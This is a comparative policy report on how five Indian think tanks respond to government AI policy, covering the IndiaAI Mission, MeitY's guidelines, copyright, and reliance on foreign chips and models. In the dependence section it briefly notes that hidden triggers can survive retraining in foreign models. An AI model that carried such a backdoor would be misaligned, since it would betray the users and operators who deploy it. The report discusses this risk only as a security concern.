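# Takshashila Institution compared with ORF, Carnegie India, CIS and IT for Change on AI policy

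## The five institutions and the Indian policies they respond to

India has no law specific to artificial intelligence (AI). The central government acts through the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which subsidises computing power, issues guidelines and amends the rules under existing laws, chiefly the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. The Takshashila Institution, the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), Carnegie India, the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) and IT for Change are five of the research and advocacy organisations that try to influence the ministry's decisions. Their researchers disagree about how binding AI rules should be, how far India can rely on foreign chips and models, and what international meetings on AI can achieve.

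### The five organisations

The Takshashila Institution, active since about 2010, is based on Church Street in central Bengaluru and is as much a school as a think tank. On Think Tanks' directory entry, *takshashila institution*, classes it as a "boundary" organisation, one with some features of a think tank that is not a traditional one. Roughly 10,000 people have taken its courses, which now include a twelve-week certificate in technology and policy and a six-week course on the politics of AI.

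Donations to Takshashila go to TI Learning Network, a not-for-profit company under Section 8 of India's Companies Act. In *Pay It Forward*, an appeal to former students for five years of annual donations, Takshashila says that tuition does not cover its full costs and that it does not tailor research to a donor's preferences. One funder, Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies, lists it as a current grantee in *The Takshashila Institution*, without giving an amount.

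Takshashila's AI work is part of its High-Tech Geopolitics programme, which deputy director Pranay Kotasthane chairs. The programme page, *Artificial Intelligence*, favours competitive markets and open technologies, and divides the field into data, compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models), models and applications. Takshashila publishes long papers, regular newspaper columns and replies to government drafts, such as a June 2026 advisory on the use of AI in courts. Few people produce this work. Bharath Reddy, an associate fellow, wrote or co-wrote seven of the eight recent publications on the page, and Arindam Goswami, a research analyst, wrote most of the recent blog posts.

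ORF, in New Delhi, is the oldest of the five. It was founded in 1990 with backing from the Reliance group of companies, and covers foreign policy, security and economics as well as technology. It publishes short online commentaries and longer briefs, and runs large conferences.

Carnegie India opened in New Delhi in 2016 as the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank based in Washington. Its scholars write papers on technology and foreign policy, and it holds the annual Global Technology Summit with India's Ministry of External Affairs.

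The Centre for Internet & Society (CIS), a Bengaluru non-profit founded in 2008, studies privacy, access to knowledge and internet governance. It often responds to government consultations, drawing on its own fieldwork. For a study of AI in Indian healthcare, CIS surveyed 150 medical professionals, 175 people from healthcare institutions and 175 from technology companies, and later used the results in a submission to MeitY.

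IT for Change, also in Bengaluru, has worked since 2000 on digital technology and social justice, focusing particularly on gender, development and the position of poorer countries. It combines research with campaigning, much of it at the United Nations.

### Whose view a document expresses

A column by a Takshashila researcher and a submission from Takshashila are different kinds of evidence of the institution's position. *Takshashila Ombudsman* sets out a code of conduct that requires all staff, fellows, scholars and members to separate their personal opinions clearly from those of the institution. (The code also commits them to put India's national interest first, which may affect how they weigh foreign suppliers against domestic ones.) The institution's "policy advisories" fall in between, since they carry its name in the title and a researcher's name as author. Because Takshashila issues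 them under its own name, it is reasonable to treat them as its position.

CIS's web pages carry a notice that the views there are the individual authors' own, unless the page states otherwise or a reader may reasonably infer otherwise. Its submission to MeitY includes the same notice but opens by naming CIS as the submitter, so readers can easily infer that the views are CIS's. The Carnegie Endowment takes no institutional positions on public policy, and ORF's online commentaries carry a notice that the views are the authors' own.

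A position belongs to an institution if the institution has filed or adopted it in its own name, and otherwise to the people who signed the piece, however senior they are. By this rule, Carnegie India strictly has no position on AI regulation, and the arguments its scholars have made are their own.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The earliest of the three policies is the IndiaAI Mission, a spending programme the government approved in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or roughly 1.25 billion US dollars at the time). The money supports compute, datasets, Indian AI models, applications and training.

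The Mission's most visible part is subsidised access for startups, researchers and developers to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. According to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which MeitY issued in November 2025, the Mission had 38,231 GPUs on offer by the end of August 2025, and a separate secure cluster of 3,000 was under construction for "sovereign and strategic" uses. Four startups were receiving help to build Indian foundation models, the large general models used as the base for other applications. The support covers up to 25% of their compute costs, 40% of it in grants and 60% in equity.

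Progress since then looks uneven. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary published by the government's press office in February 2026, puts the number of GPUs at "38,000+" against a target of 100,000. Either the count had barely moved in half a year or the press office reused the older figure. Over the same months, AIKosh, the Mission's data-sharing platform, grew from 1,500 datasets to more than 9,500, though its number of models rose only from 217 to 273.

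The government is still buying computing capacity. In October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a tender for a five-year supply. He estimated demand at 10,000 GPUs, of which the first tender covers 5,000, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Both figures are modest compared with the gap of some 62,000 that remained in February.

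### The January 2025 draft report

Alongside the Mission's spending, MeitY worked on rules for AI. In November 2023 it set up a subcommittee to look for gaps in Indian law and propose a framework for governing AI. On 6 January 2025 it published the "Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development" for public comment.

The subcommittee mostly proposed new government bodies. It wanted MeitY and the Principal Scientific Adviser to establish an "empowered mechanism" to coordinate AI policy across ministries. A technical secretariat inside MeitY, with industry experts and officials on loan from other departments, would support it. Neither body would have a statutory basis for now, because the subcommittee thought that step needed more analysis.

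The secretariat would have two main jobs. It would run an AI incident database to record problems that occur in practice, drawing partly on reports from public bodies that use AI. It would also obtain voluntary commitments to transparency from companies in general, and a baseline of further commitments for highly capable or widely used systems.

A subgroup would also suggest measures for the Digital India Act, the government's planned replacement for the Information Technology Act. CIS pointed out in its reply to the draft that MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, had said that same month the ministry was in no hurry to pursue either the new Act or a regulatory framework for AI.

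### The 2025 Guidelines

MeitY appointed a new drafting committee in July 2025 to take account of the public comments, and released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November. Based on its assessment of the risks, the committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at this stage. It recommended that sector regulators, such as the central bank in finance, govern the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

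Seven principles, or "sutras", stand at the head of the document. The committee adapted them from a report on AI in finance that a panel of the Reserve Bank of India had published that August:

- trust is the foundation
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

Most of these principles would fit any country's AI policy. "Innovation over restraint" is the distinctive one, but its wording is narrower than its title. It gives responsible innovation priority over cautionary restraint when all other things are equal. Read strictly, this is a tie-breaker that doesn't settle cases where the evidence of harm is strong.

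The decision against an AI law is based on a review of existing laws. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code already cover impersonation by deepfake, for example, and the data protection act governs training on personal data without consent. But the committee also found gaps. The Information Technology Act defines "intermediary" broadly enough to include search engines and even cyber cafes, and it protects intermediaries from liability for other people's content only if they do not select or modify it. A system that generates text or images would often not meet that condition. The committee therefore asked for an amendment to clarify how the law classifies AI systems and who is liable for them. It also called for a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, since a model that reads scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, and favoured a copyright exception for text and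 data mining.

The committee relied on voluntary measures for everything else, backed by what Indian officials call a techno-legal approach, which means enforcing legal rules partly through technical measures built into AI systems, such as watermarks on generated images. It advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless these prove necessary, but said some baseline measures may become mandatory as the industry matures. Enforcement is the weak point. In the government's own summary, PIB notes that current voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable, and that it is not clear enough how liability is divided among developers, deployers and users.

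The institutional plan builds on the one in the January 2025 draft report and keeps its incident database. An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across government, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it, and the AI Safety Institute, which the IndiaAI Mission had already set up, would draft standards and do testing and research. The action plan puts the governance bodies, risk frameworks and voluntary commitments in the short term; common standards, a working incident database and amendments to existing laws in the medium term; and new laws in the long term.

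### What had happened by late 2026

The government soon departed from this sequence. In February 2026, the month New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, it used its existing powers to amend the IT rules and impose a binding duty on online platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours after a court or competent authority flags it.

On 30 March 2026, Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, chaired by Nishikant Dubey, reported on the effects of AI. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* lists the three barriers the committee saw to using AI at scale in India: limited computing facilities, a shortage of skills and a lack of adequate datasets. The committee considered access to data the most serious, although public debate focuses on GPU counts. Its recommendations, which do not bind the government, included exploring a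 comprehensive law against the misuse of AI, less than five months after MeitY's committee had found no need for a separate AI statute.

In April the government formed an AI Governance and Economic Group, with a separate Technology and Policy Expert Committee drawn from industry and the Indian Institutes of Technology, according to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026). These appear to be the two bodies that the 2025 Guidelines proposed, with the coordinating body renamed and given an economic brief. The group expected to concentrate funding on a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education that could show measurable results within 12 to 18 months. Unnamed senior officials told Aryan that it would also push for a unified legal framework covering every company that offers AI services in India. If so, the group began advocating binding rules within months of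 being proposed as the coordinator of a voluntary regime.

The ministry's language changed over the summer. Krishnan, who in January 2025 had been in no hurry, said on 3 July 2026 that new rules under existing laws had met the initial concerns but that "we may need to make a new law" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month, with safety as its most important subject. Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) contrasts this with the government's statement to the upper house of parliament on 19 December 2025 that India did not need a single law across sectors at that stage. Vaishnaw did not explain the change, and still insisted that law alone could not regulate AI and that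 industry must take the primary responsibility.

The government has been slower to deliver policies than to announce them. A separate government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. It still had not prepared that paper in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). MeitY did launch a handbook at the end of October on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). The parliamentary committee had ranked data as the highest barrier.

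The consultation paper missed its November date. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (Hindustan Times, 6 December 2026).

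## Whether AI rules should be binding or voluntary

Any AI law that MeitY now drafts will have to settle which duties are binding on companies, and whether those duties apply before a system causes harm. Takshashila's position seems to depend on who uses the AI. It favours light rules for companies that build and sell AI, but enforceable tests for courts that use it.

### Takshashila's framework

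Takshashila set out its general approach in *A Pathway to AI Governance*, a 2023 discussion document by researchers in its High-Tech Geopolitics programme. The document treats the AI industry as a supply chain with four stages (data, computation, models and applications) and assesses it against five values: human flourishing, democracy, a stable global order, competition and planetary sustainability.

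The researchers focus most on competition. They worry about vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of the chain. Google, for example, designs its own chips, holds large private datasets, trains models and builds them into its own products. An Indian start-up that rents servers from such a company may end up competing with its supplier. The researchers argue that if the government keeps the market for data, computation and models competitive, applications can largely be left to the market.

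They make an exception for high-stakes applications, for which they recommend a risk-based framework like the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary and carries no penalties. The researchers want regular reviews and feedback from developers, users and regulators, but they don't specify who would decide that an application is high-stakes, or what would happen to a company that ignored the decision.

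Elsewhere they accept binding rules. Companies would need people's explicit permission to acquire or sell their personal data. A new public body would audit government agencies and enforce common data standards. For cloud providers, though, they prefer codes of conduct that an industry-led body would write and enforce.

The researchers also distrust rules that large companies request. They note that executives at Microsoft and OpenAI had called for licences for the most powerful AI tools, and warn against regulatory capture, in which leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. The cost of a licence may keep small companies out of the market, even if large ones can easily afford it.

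### Stricter rules for courts

In June 2026 the Supreme Court of India asked for comments on draft regulations for AI use in courts. Bharath Reddy replied for Takshashila in a policy advisory, *Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026*. Reddy supported the draft's bans on using AI to decide cases, score people's risk or profile them. Reddy also praised a clause titled "Innovation over Restraint", a principle that appears in the 2025 Guidelines.

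Reddy wanted stricter rules than the court's draft contained on three points, including audits. The draft allowed only in-house audits, to keep source code and data on court premises. Reddy objected that a body that buys and runs a system cannot provide credible outside assurance by auditing itself. Reddy suggested that independent auditors with security clearance could work under confidentiality agreements, inside the court's own testing facility if necessary.

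The second change concerns human oversight. The draft's impact assessment checks that a person reviews what the AI produces. Reddy wanted it to test whether that person can judge independently, because people who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much, especially when the systems are usually right. Each system would show its confidence in each output and log how often officers overrule it, since an officer who never does may be approving outputs without reading them.

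Reddy also proposed compulsory bias tests. Courts would measure each system's performance separately by caste, religion, sex, gender, disability, language and economic status, and record the results in a register. Reddy considers some bias unavoidable in systems trained on historical data, so a named officer or body would have to certify that the remaining bias was acceptable for the system's purpose.

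Other recommendations would loosen the draft. AI-generated case citations would need a full check, but translations of routine notices would not. Companies that merely adapt their own large models for court use would keep ownership of them, because Reddy feared a blanket ban on exclusive rights would drive away the most capable suppliers.

All this is much more specific than the Pathway paper, and it would bind the institution that uses the AI. The two positions are compatible, because a litigant cannot take a case to a competing court and so is not protected by competition. It is less clear whether Takshashila would impose similar duties on a private bank or hospital.

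### Replies to the January 2025 draft

CIS and IT for Change both replied to MeitY's January 2025 draft report. No reply from Takshashila, ORF or Carnegie India was found, although one may exist.

The most important disagreement is about timing. The subcommittee wanted an incident database to guide the government's response to problems with AI. CIS objected that a database records incidents only after someone has been harmed, and asked for risk assessments before deployment. It also doubted that public bodies could supply good reports, since they often use systems they didn't build and may not understand how those systems fail. CIS proposed starting the database with risks that academics, civil society and international organisations have already documented, and opening it to researchers and civil society groups.

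IT for Change went further towards legal obligation, asking for binding baseline duties, impact assessments and mandatory reporting of serious incidents, within a human rights approach that covers the development, deployment and use of AI. On deepfakes, it pointed to Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, which says that those who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial.

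On transparency, the subcommittee had proposed voluntary commitments and mentioned peer review by third parties. CIS suggested adding audits but did not say whether the law should require them. It did not ask for a separate AI law, but wanted the government to first map existing central and state rules and check whether regulators such as the Competition Commission of India can apply them to AI.

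CIS supported its case for audits with its survey of AI in healthcare, conducted between January and April 2024, in which 77% of healthcare institutions and 64% of technology companies had audited or evaluated their data privacy and security measures. The text of the submission gives sample sizes of 150 medical professionals, 175 healthcare institutions and 175 technology companies, but the note under the chart gives 133, 162 and 171. The lower numbers may cover only those who answered this question, but CIS does not explain the difference. With either sample size, more than 60 technology companies did not report an audit or evaluation. The question was about data protection, so the figures do not show how many organisations check whether their AI gives accurate medical advice.

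CIS also worried about who would staff the technical secretariat. It proposed a cap on the share of industry representatives, full disclosure of experts' affiliations, and seats for civil society. Both CIS and Takshashila feared regulatory capture. CIS would limit industry's influence inside the regulator, while Takshashila relies mainly on market competition.

CIS's last major objection was to the techno-legal approach. It wanted the government to assess central and state capacity first, and to consider people without internet access. It cited Andhra Pradesh's Bhumi programme, which put land records on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. The programme had some success but also weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people.

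### Carnegie India's case for waiting

Carnegie India makes the most detailed case for voluntary rules. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) drew on several months of public and private discussions and on seventeen anonymous interviews with senior officials, industry executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. They found broad agreement that India did not need a comprehensive AI law for the time being, though some lawyers wanted a separate AI law. They do not state how many interviewees came from each group, so it is hard to judge how broad the agreement was.

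Mohanty and Sahu recommended self-regulation for at least the next six to twelve months. Companies would make voluntary commitments on safety and testing, misinformation, privacy and security, and industry bodies would write codes for particular sectors and types of company. Meanwhile, the government would look for gaps in existing law. They expected that some risks, such as job losses, would need no new regulation, and that clarifications or small amendments would deal with deepfakes. They were open to a few new rights, including a right to compensation for the misuse of AI and a right to object to automated decisions.

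They also wanted Parliament to give the government reserve powers. If there was evidence of a market failure, the government could impose duties such as testing, audits or human oversight on any class of company. Their proposal was therefore less permissive than pure self-regulation. MeitY issued the 2025 Guidelines just as the twelve months ended, and kept the voluntary approach.

The similarity between the two documents is unsurprising because Mohanty helped write both. Mondaq's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* lists Mohanty on the drafting committee, along with the lawyer Rahul Matthan. Mohanty and Matthan had also taken part in Takshashila's roundtable on the Pathway paper. They may not have agreed with everything in that paper, but the three documents are not independent endorsements of voluntary rules. No signed commentary by ORF researchers on the 2025 Guidelines was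 found, so their views on the Guidelines are unknown.

Mohanty and Sahu's argument is partly about cost. They found no estimate of what an AI law would cost Indian businesses, but they cite the European Commission's estimate of €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion for complying with the EU's AI Act. An Indian rule had also recently failed. In March 2024 the government told companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models, then withdrew the order after sharp criticism.

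The stronger part of the argument is about state capacity. Interviewees described a government that lacks technical expertise and investigative powers, issues guidance late or unclearly, enforces rules inconsistently and offers poor channels for complaints. A complicated law would probably work badly under these conditions. But voluntary commitments also need someone to check them, and Mohanty and Sahu accept that the state has to improve. They propose an AI safety institute, and either more resources for MeitY or a new regulator.

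Co-regulation, in which the government develops or endorses standards together with industry, would be a middle course. Many of the experts told Mohanty and Sahu that India urgently needed it. But Mohanty and Sahu advised against it until it had worked in other fields, citing conflicts of interest, a lack of financial independence and the government's rejection of several proposals from the online gaming industry.

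The main objection to voluntary rules is that companies can choose the promises that are easiest to keep. One executive told Mohanty and Sahu that companies have good commercial reasons to comply, such as winning procurement contracts. But start-ups may treat self-regulation as a set of "low-effort promises" that make them look serious. Another expert said self-regulation does little to separate good actors from bad ones. In the CIS survey, about a third of the technology companies had not reported even a review of their data security, which fits this concern.

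The trigger for the reserve powers is also a problem. The government would act on evidence of harm, but companies have little reason to volunteer evidence that may bring new duties. Mandatory incident reporting, as IT for Change proposes, would make Mohanty and Sahu's own plan work better and would be a much smaller burden than a comprehensive law.

### Training models on copyrighted work

The institutions line up differently on copyright. In December 2025 a committee under the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) published *One Nation One License One Payment*, a working paper on AI and copyright whose second part is still to come. It proposed a compulsory licence under which AI companies could train on any copyrighted work, owners could not opt out, and a single body would collect and distribute royalties.

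Most of the technology companies and groups the committee consulted wanted a blanket exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, which would let them train AI without paying. The content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licences. IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) notes that the committee rejected both. Only a month earlier, MeitY's own committee had favoured a mining exception.

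Takshashila's February 2026 advisory, *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*, opposed the compulsory licence. It proposed a mining exception for commercial and non-commercial training, with a machine-readable opt-out such as a robots.txt file, which lists the pages on a website that crawlers should avoid. Creators who opt out could join data cooperatives, which would pool their work and negotiate licences with AI companies. Takshashila prefers several competing cooperatives to a single state-mandated body that sets one price for everyone.

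Part of Takshashila's case is about access to models. The DPIIT committee wanted companies to pay a share of their global revenue, and Takshashila fears that Indian start-ups would move abroad and foreign developers would leave India. Indian companies that build applications would then have fewer models to choose from. Takshashila cites Canada as a precedent, saying that platforms there turned off news after a law required them to pay publishers. This is true of Meta, which blocked news, but Google agreed to pay and kept its links.

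Takshashila also doubts that the money would reach creators. A rough calculation in SpicyIP's *Comments to the DPIIT on their GenAI Copyright Working Paper* (2026) supports this. If OpenAI paid royalties of 10% on a projected annual revenue of $20 billion, and a billion copyright owners shared them equally, each would receive $2. The calculation covers only one company, but SpicyIP considers a 10% rate unrealistically generous. But under Takshashila's exception, creators who do not opt out would receive nothing.

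The advisory does include a binding duty for AI developers to keep careful records of where their training data came from. Rights-holders or their cooperatives would have to prove infringement. Takshashila does not explain who could inspect the records, and it objects to the DPIIT committee's demand for detailed disclosure of training data, which it regards as a trade secret. Without access to the records, a novelist would find it very hard to prove that a company had ignored an opt-out.

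CIS is stricter than Takshashila on risk assessment but at least as permissive on training AI with copyrighted work. In its March 2025 reply to MeitY, CIS called the presumption that such training is infringement "premature and unfounded". It argued that training, unlike reading, does not use a work for its expression. CIS also read the "fair dealing" clause of the Copyright Act more broadly than MeitY's subcommittee had. It recommended suitable exceptions if India wants to build its own foundation models, and suggested that lawmakers distinguish between types of work and public-interest purposes, whereas Takshashila's exception would apply whatever the purpose.

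IT for Change's comments on generative AI also date from early 2025, before DPIIT proposed the compulsory licence. Takshashila has taken a position on the proposal, but no response from IT for Change or CIS was found.

### An illustration: a hospital's diagnostic tool

To see the practical differences, suppose a private hospital buys an AI tool that looks for lung cancer in scans. The developer trained it mainly on data from European and North American patients. At this hospital it misses tumours, more often in women than in men, and doctors send patients home without treatment.

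Takshashila and CIS both anticipated the underlying cause. Takshashila notes in the Pathway paper that race, gender and lifestyle can affect a person's risk of disease, and wants the government to pay for medical datasets that represent the population. CIS found in its healthcare study that the quality of Indian data was a common concern, and that some developers relied on data from richer countries. Better data would make the error less likely, but neither organisation's advice on data would stop a hospital from buying a tool developed without such data.

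The Pathway paper's framework would recommend caution before the purchase because the application is high-stakes. If the framework remained as voluntary as NIST's, the hospital could still buy the tool without testing it. Under Mohanty and Sahu's plan, the developer might have promised to test it, but the value of that promise would depend largely on whether it covered Indian patients. CIS would have someone assess the risks before deployment, using tests designed for diagnosis, since a tool that detects disease can fail differently from one that scores borrowers. IT for Change would require an impact assessment. Either assessment could reveal the problem if it compared results for women and men.

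Patients who have been harmed can turn to existing law, but it is unclear how a court would divide liability between the developer and the hospital. Mohanty and Sahu would treat the misdiagnoses as evidence that could justify compulsory testing of similar tools, and they have suggested a right to compensation. CIS wants people affected by AI to be able to seek redress, and its open database would let outside researchers look for the same fault elsewhere. Under IT for Change's mandatory reporting, the hospital would have to report a serious incident.

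All of these remedies require someone to notice the error. A missed tumour may be discovered only months later, at another hospital, where nobody knows that an AI tool read the first scan. Takshashila's advisory proposes safeguards that would help here, but it covers only courts. In hospitals, reporting the tool's results separately for women and men could reveal the fault before any patient was harmed, and logging how often doctors overruled the tool could reveal that they had stopped checking it.

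## Dependence on foreign chips, computing power and models

India can regulate how its companies use AI, but it has much less control over whether they can get it. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic took its latest models offline to comply with new US export controls. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, according to industry estimates in The Indian Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026). PSUWatch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant* reports that Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government think tank NITI Aayog, concluded that India would have to become self-reliant in technology. After talks with American officials, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said "We can't have abrupt cut-offs", according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026).

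Takshashila's researchers would draw a different lesson than Karandikar does. They think that the danger is depending on one supplier, and that India should keep several suppliers rather than try to replace them all.

### Takshashila's case for many suppliers

The 2023 Pathway paper began with cloud computing. Indian AI companies rented most of their computing power from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which could make it expensive to leave by charging high fees for moving data out. The Takshashila Institution asked for more competition among these providers and for regular grants to important open-source projects, whether Indian or foreign. It also wanted sovereign computing resources for military and government use, which companies and universities could share. But it warned that start-ups relying on a public supercomputer might end up with slower machines than their competitors, because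 chips improve so quickly.

In March 2026, after the AI Impact Summit, Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* argued that India may not be able to build a fully domestic supply chain. The IndiaAI Mission has about $1.2 billion to spend over five years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $91 billion on capital projects in 2025, or about 380 times the Mission's average annual budget.

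This comparison makes building a single model look harder than it is, because Alphabet's data centres serve all its businesses. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) estimates that it costs around $200 million to train a frontier open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The Mission's whole budget would pay for six such training runs, with nothing left for data, staff or failed experiments. India could probably afford to train one good model, but not a new one every few months.

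The March post proposes open source, practical uses and wide adoption instead. Open models let Indian companies keep control of their data and run the software where they like. These models usually lag behind the best proprietary ones, but the post describes the gap as acceptable for most purposes. In one example, an app identifies crop pests with a specialised model trained on local crops and diseases, and a small language model explains the diagnosis to the farmer in her own language. Collecting the data is the hard part, because it often doesn't exist yet.

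In *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, Kotasthane (2026) applies the same reasoning to each layer of the industry. India is strong in applications and chip design but imports most of its chips and models. Kotasthane wants India to use American proprietary models where they are best, Chinese open models where they are useful, and Indian models where dependence is unacceptable. In March 2026 Sarvam AI, an Indian start-up, released a 105-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch on the Mission's chips. Kotasthane accepts that the model does not match the leading models in scale.

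Kotasthane rules out Huawei's AI chips on security grounds but argues that India can still use Chinese models, because they can run on any suitable hardware. The exceptions are defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, because nobody can fully audit a model's training data after training and some hidden triggers survive retraining. For these uses, Kotasthane recommends that India adapt reliable open models on infrastructure it controls. This leaves India with fewer suppliers in the fields where losing one would do the most harm.

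Kotasthane also worries about CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI engineers use to program GPUs. Switching to another company's chips means rewriting code, which ties India to one company's products and one government's export policy. He therefore wants the IndiaAI Mission to fund open-source software that lets the same programs run on different chips. This would cost much less than a chip factory and would be useful whoever wins the competition between the US and China.

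### US export controls and Pax Silica

Takshashila's researchers have opposed or doubted US controls on two grounds. The first is the controls' direct effect on India. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Framework, which would have capped India's chip imports at the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s from 2025 to 2027. The Trump administration repealed it that May. Takshashila's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* attributes the repeal partly to the damage to relations with second-tier countries such as India. In *Fathoming America's plan to manage AI proliferation*, Prasad, Reddy and Panicker warned that controls would probably persist in other forms. They did, and a year later they affected Anthropic's Indian customers.

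Kotasthane also argues that the controls have kept China from making the most advanced chips but not from building competitive models. If the controls did succeed, India would depend more heavily on the United States. He therefore advises India to be cautious about endorsing them and to resist any coalition that would restrict the release of open models.

The evidence that chip controls have failed is weaker than Kotasthane suggests, because Chinese companies have not been fully cut off from the chips. The August paper by Kotasthane and colleagues cites a White House official who accused Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, of using advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand. In November 2026 the United States moved to restrict this route. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia face curbs as transshipment points, according to an American analyst in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to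 scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026). In *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* (2026), The Economist expects the latest controls to do serious but temporary damage to that industry. If so, Indian companies that rely on Chinese models could also suffer.

American policy is hard to plan around. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China and strictly enforcing export controls, and expects a policy somewhere in between.

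India's main protection is supposed to be Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on supplies of chips and other AI inputs. Kotasthane says India joined in February 2026. In April, Kotasthane warned that membership did not guarantee any quantity or price, and urged India to negotiate firm commitments on cloud computing and access to models. The warning soon looked justified, because India was already a member when Anthropic withdrew its models in June.

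Carnegie India's scholars are somewhat more optimistic. In research that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) published in March, they say that strict rules of origin in India's interim trade deal with the United States will help India look like a trustworthy partner. But they also find India's position modest in nearly every part of the AI industry, and expect any Indian ban on Chinese suppliers to follow India's own security concerns rather than Washington's wishes. There is some agreement with Takshashila on open models. Participants in a discussion that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarised in April felt strongly that export controls should not apply to open models, though they were thinking mainly of American ones and wanted to preserve American leadership.

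No statement by ORF, CIS or IT for Change on US chip controls or Pax Silica turned up, although one may exist.

### Why China gives models away

Takshashila's plan depends heavily on China, whose companies release many of the best open models. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an OpenRouter study in which Chinese open models' share of use rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to different models, so the figures describe its own customers and may not hold for the whole market.

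Kotasthane and colleagues give five reasons for China's generosity:

- Training is relatively cheap, partly because of efficient designs and partly because of distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- Successful models bring China prestige.
- Free models force American companies to lower their prices.
- State-directed finance helps companies to bear the losses.
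- Wider use of AI increases demand for Chinese cloud services, energy equipment and hardware.

They reject another common explanation, that Chinese companies release models because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. Alibaba has China's largest cloud infrastructure and has also published the most open models. If a chip shortage were the main reason, Alibaba should have been among the last to release its models openly.

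Several independent motives make the policy durable, but Kotasthane and colleagues don't expect it to last forever. They identify three conditions that would make restriction attractive to Beijing. The industry would have to shrink from hundreds of developers to perhaps five to eight large firms that the state can coordinate. Foreign developers would have to depend on Chinese cloud services so much that leaving would be expensive. Developers in other countries would have to release enough open models that further Chinese releases did little extra harm to American companies. In August 2026 they thought the first condition was on its way to being met, the second was at an early stage and the third was unmet. They predicted gradual restrictions from late 2028.

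China's commerce ministry moved much sooner, proposing export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, ten weeks after the paper appeared, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology. They would not cover access through websites, apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), where the model stays on the developer's servers. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

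Kotasthane and colleagues were roughly right about the form the restrictions would take. They predicted that China would keep selling access through APIs but require licences to deploy the strongest models abroad. However, none of their three conditions for restriction had been fully met. Those conditions mostly describe when restriction would make commercial and diplomatic sense, but the ministry also cited the security risk of people misusing systems that can write malicious software. Security fears can grow much faster than dependence on a cloud provider, so late 2028 now looks too late a date to plan around.

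The proposals were not a ban, though. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-linked account in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is keeping the supply open while making clear that it can shut it off. Takshashila's researchers reached a similar view. Bharath Reddy's October column for The Indian Express, listed on the Takshashila Institution's website, calls the order "a switch, not a wall" in its title. In the title of his November post, Arindam Goswami tells readers to ignore the list of technologies and watch the registration requirement. His advice is sensible because exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, a month before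 the public consultation closed.

### If open models stop coming or fall behind

If Chinese model releases stopped, Indian companies could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but these would gradually become outdated. The damage would depend on how long other developers took to catch up, which Kotasthane and colleagues call the compensation delay. If the delay lasted only a few months, China would lose customers and gain little, but if it lasted 12 to 18 months, Beijing could bargain with countries that had built their AI industries on its models.

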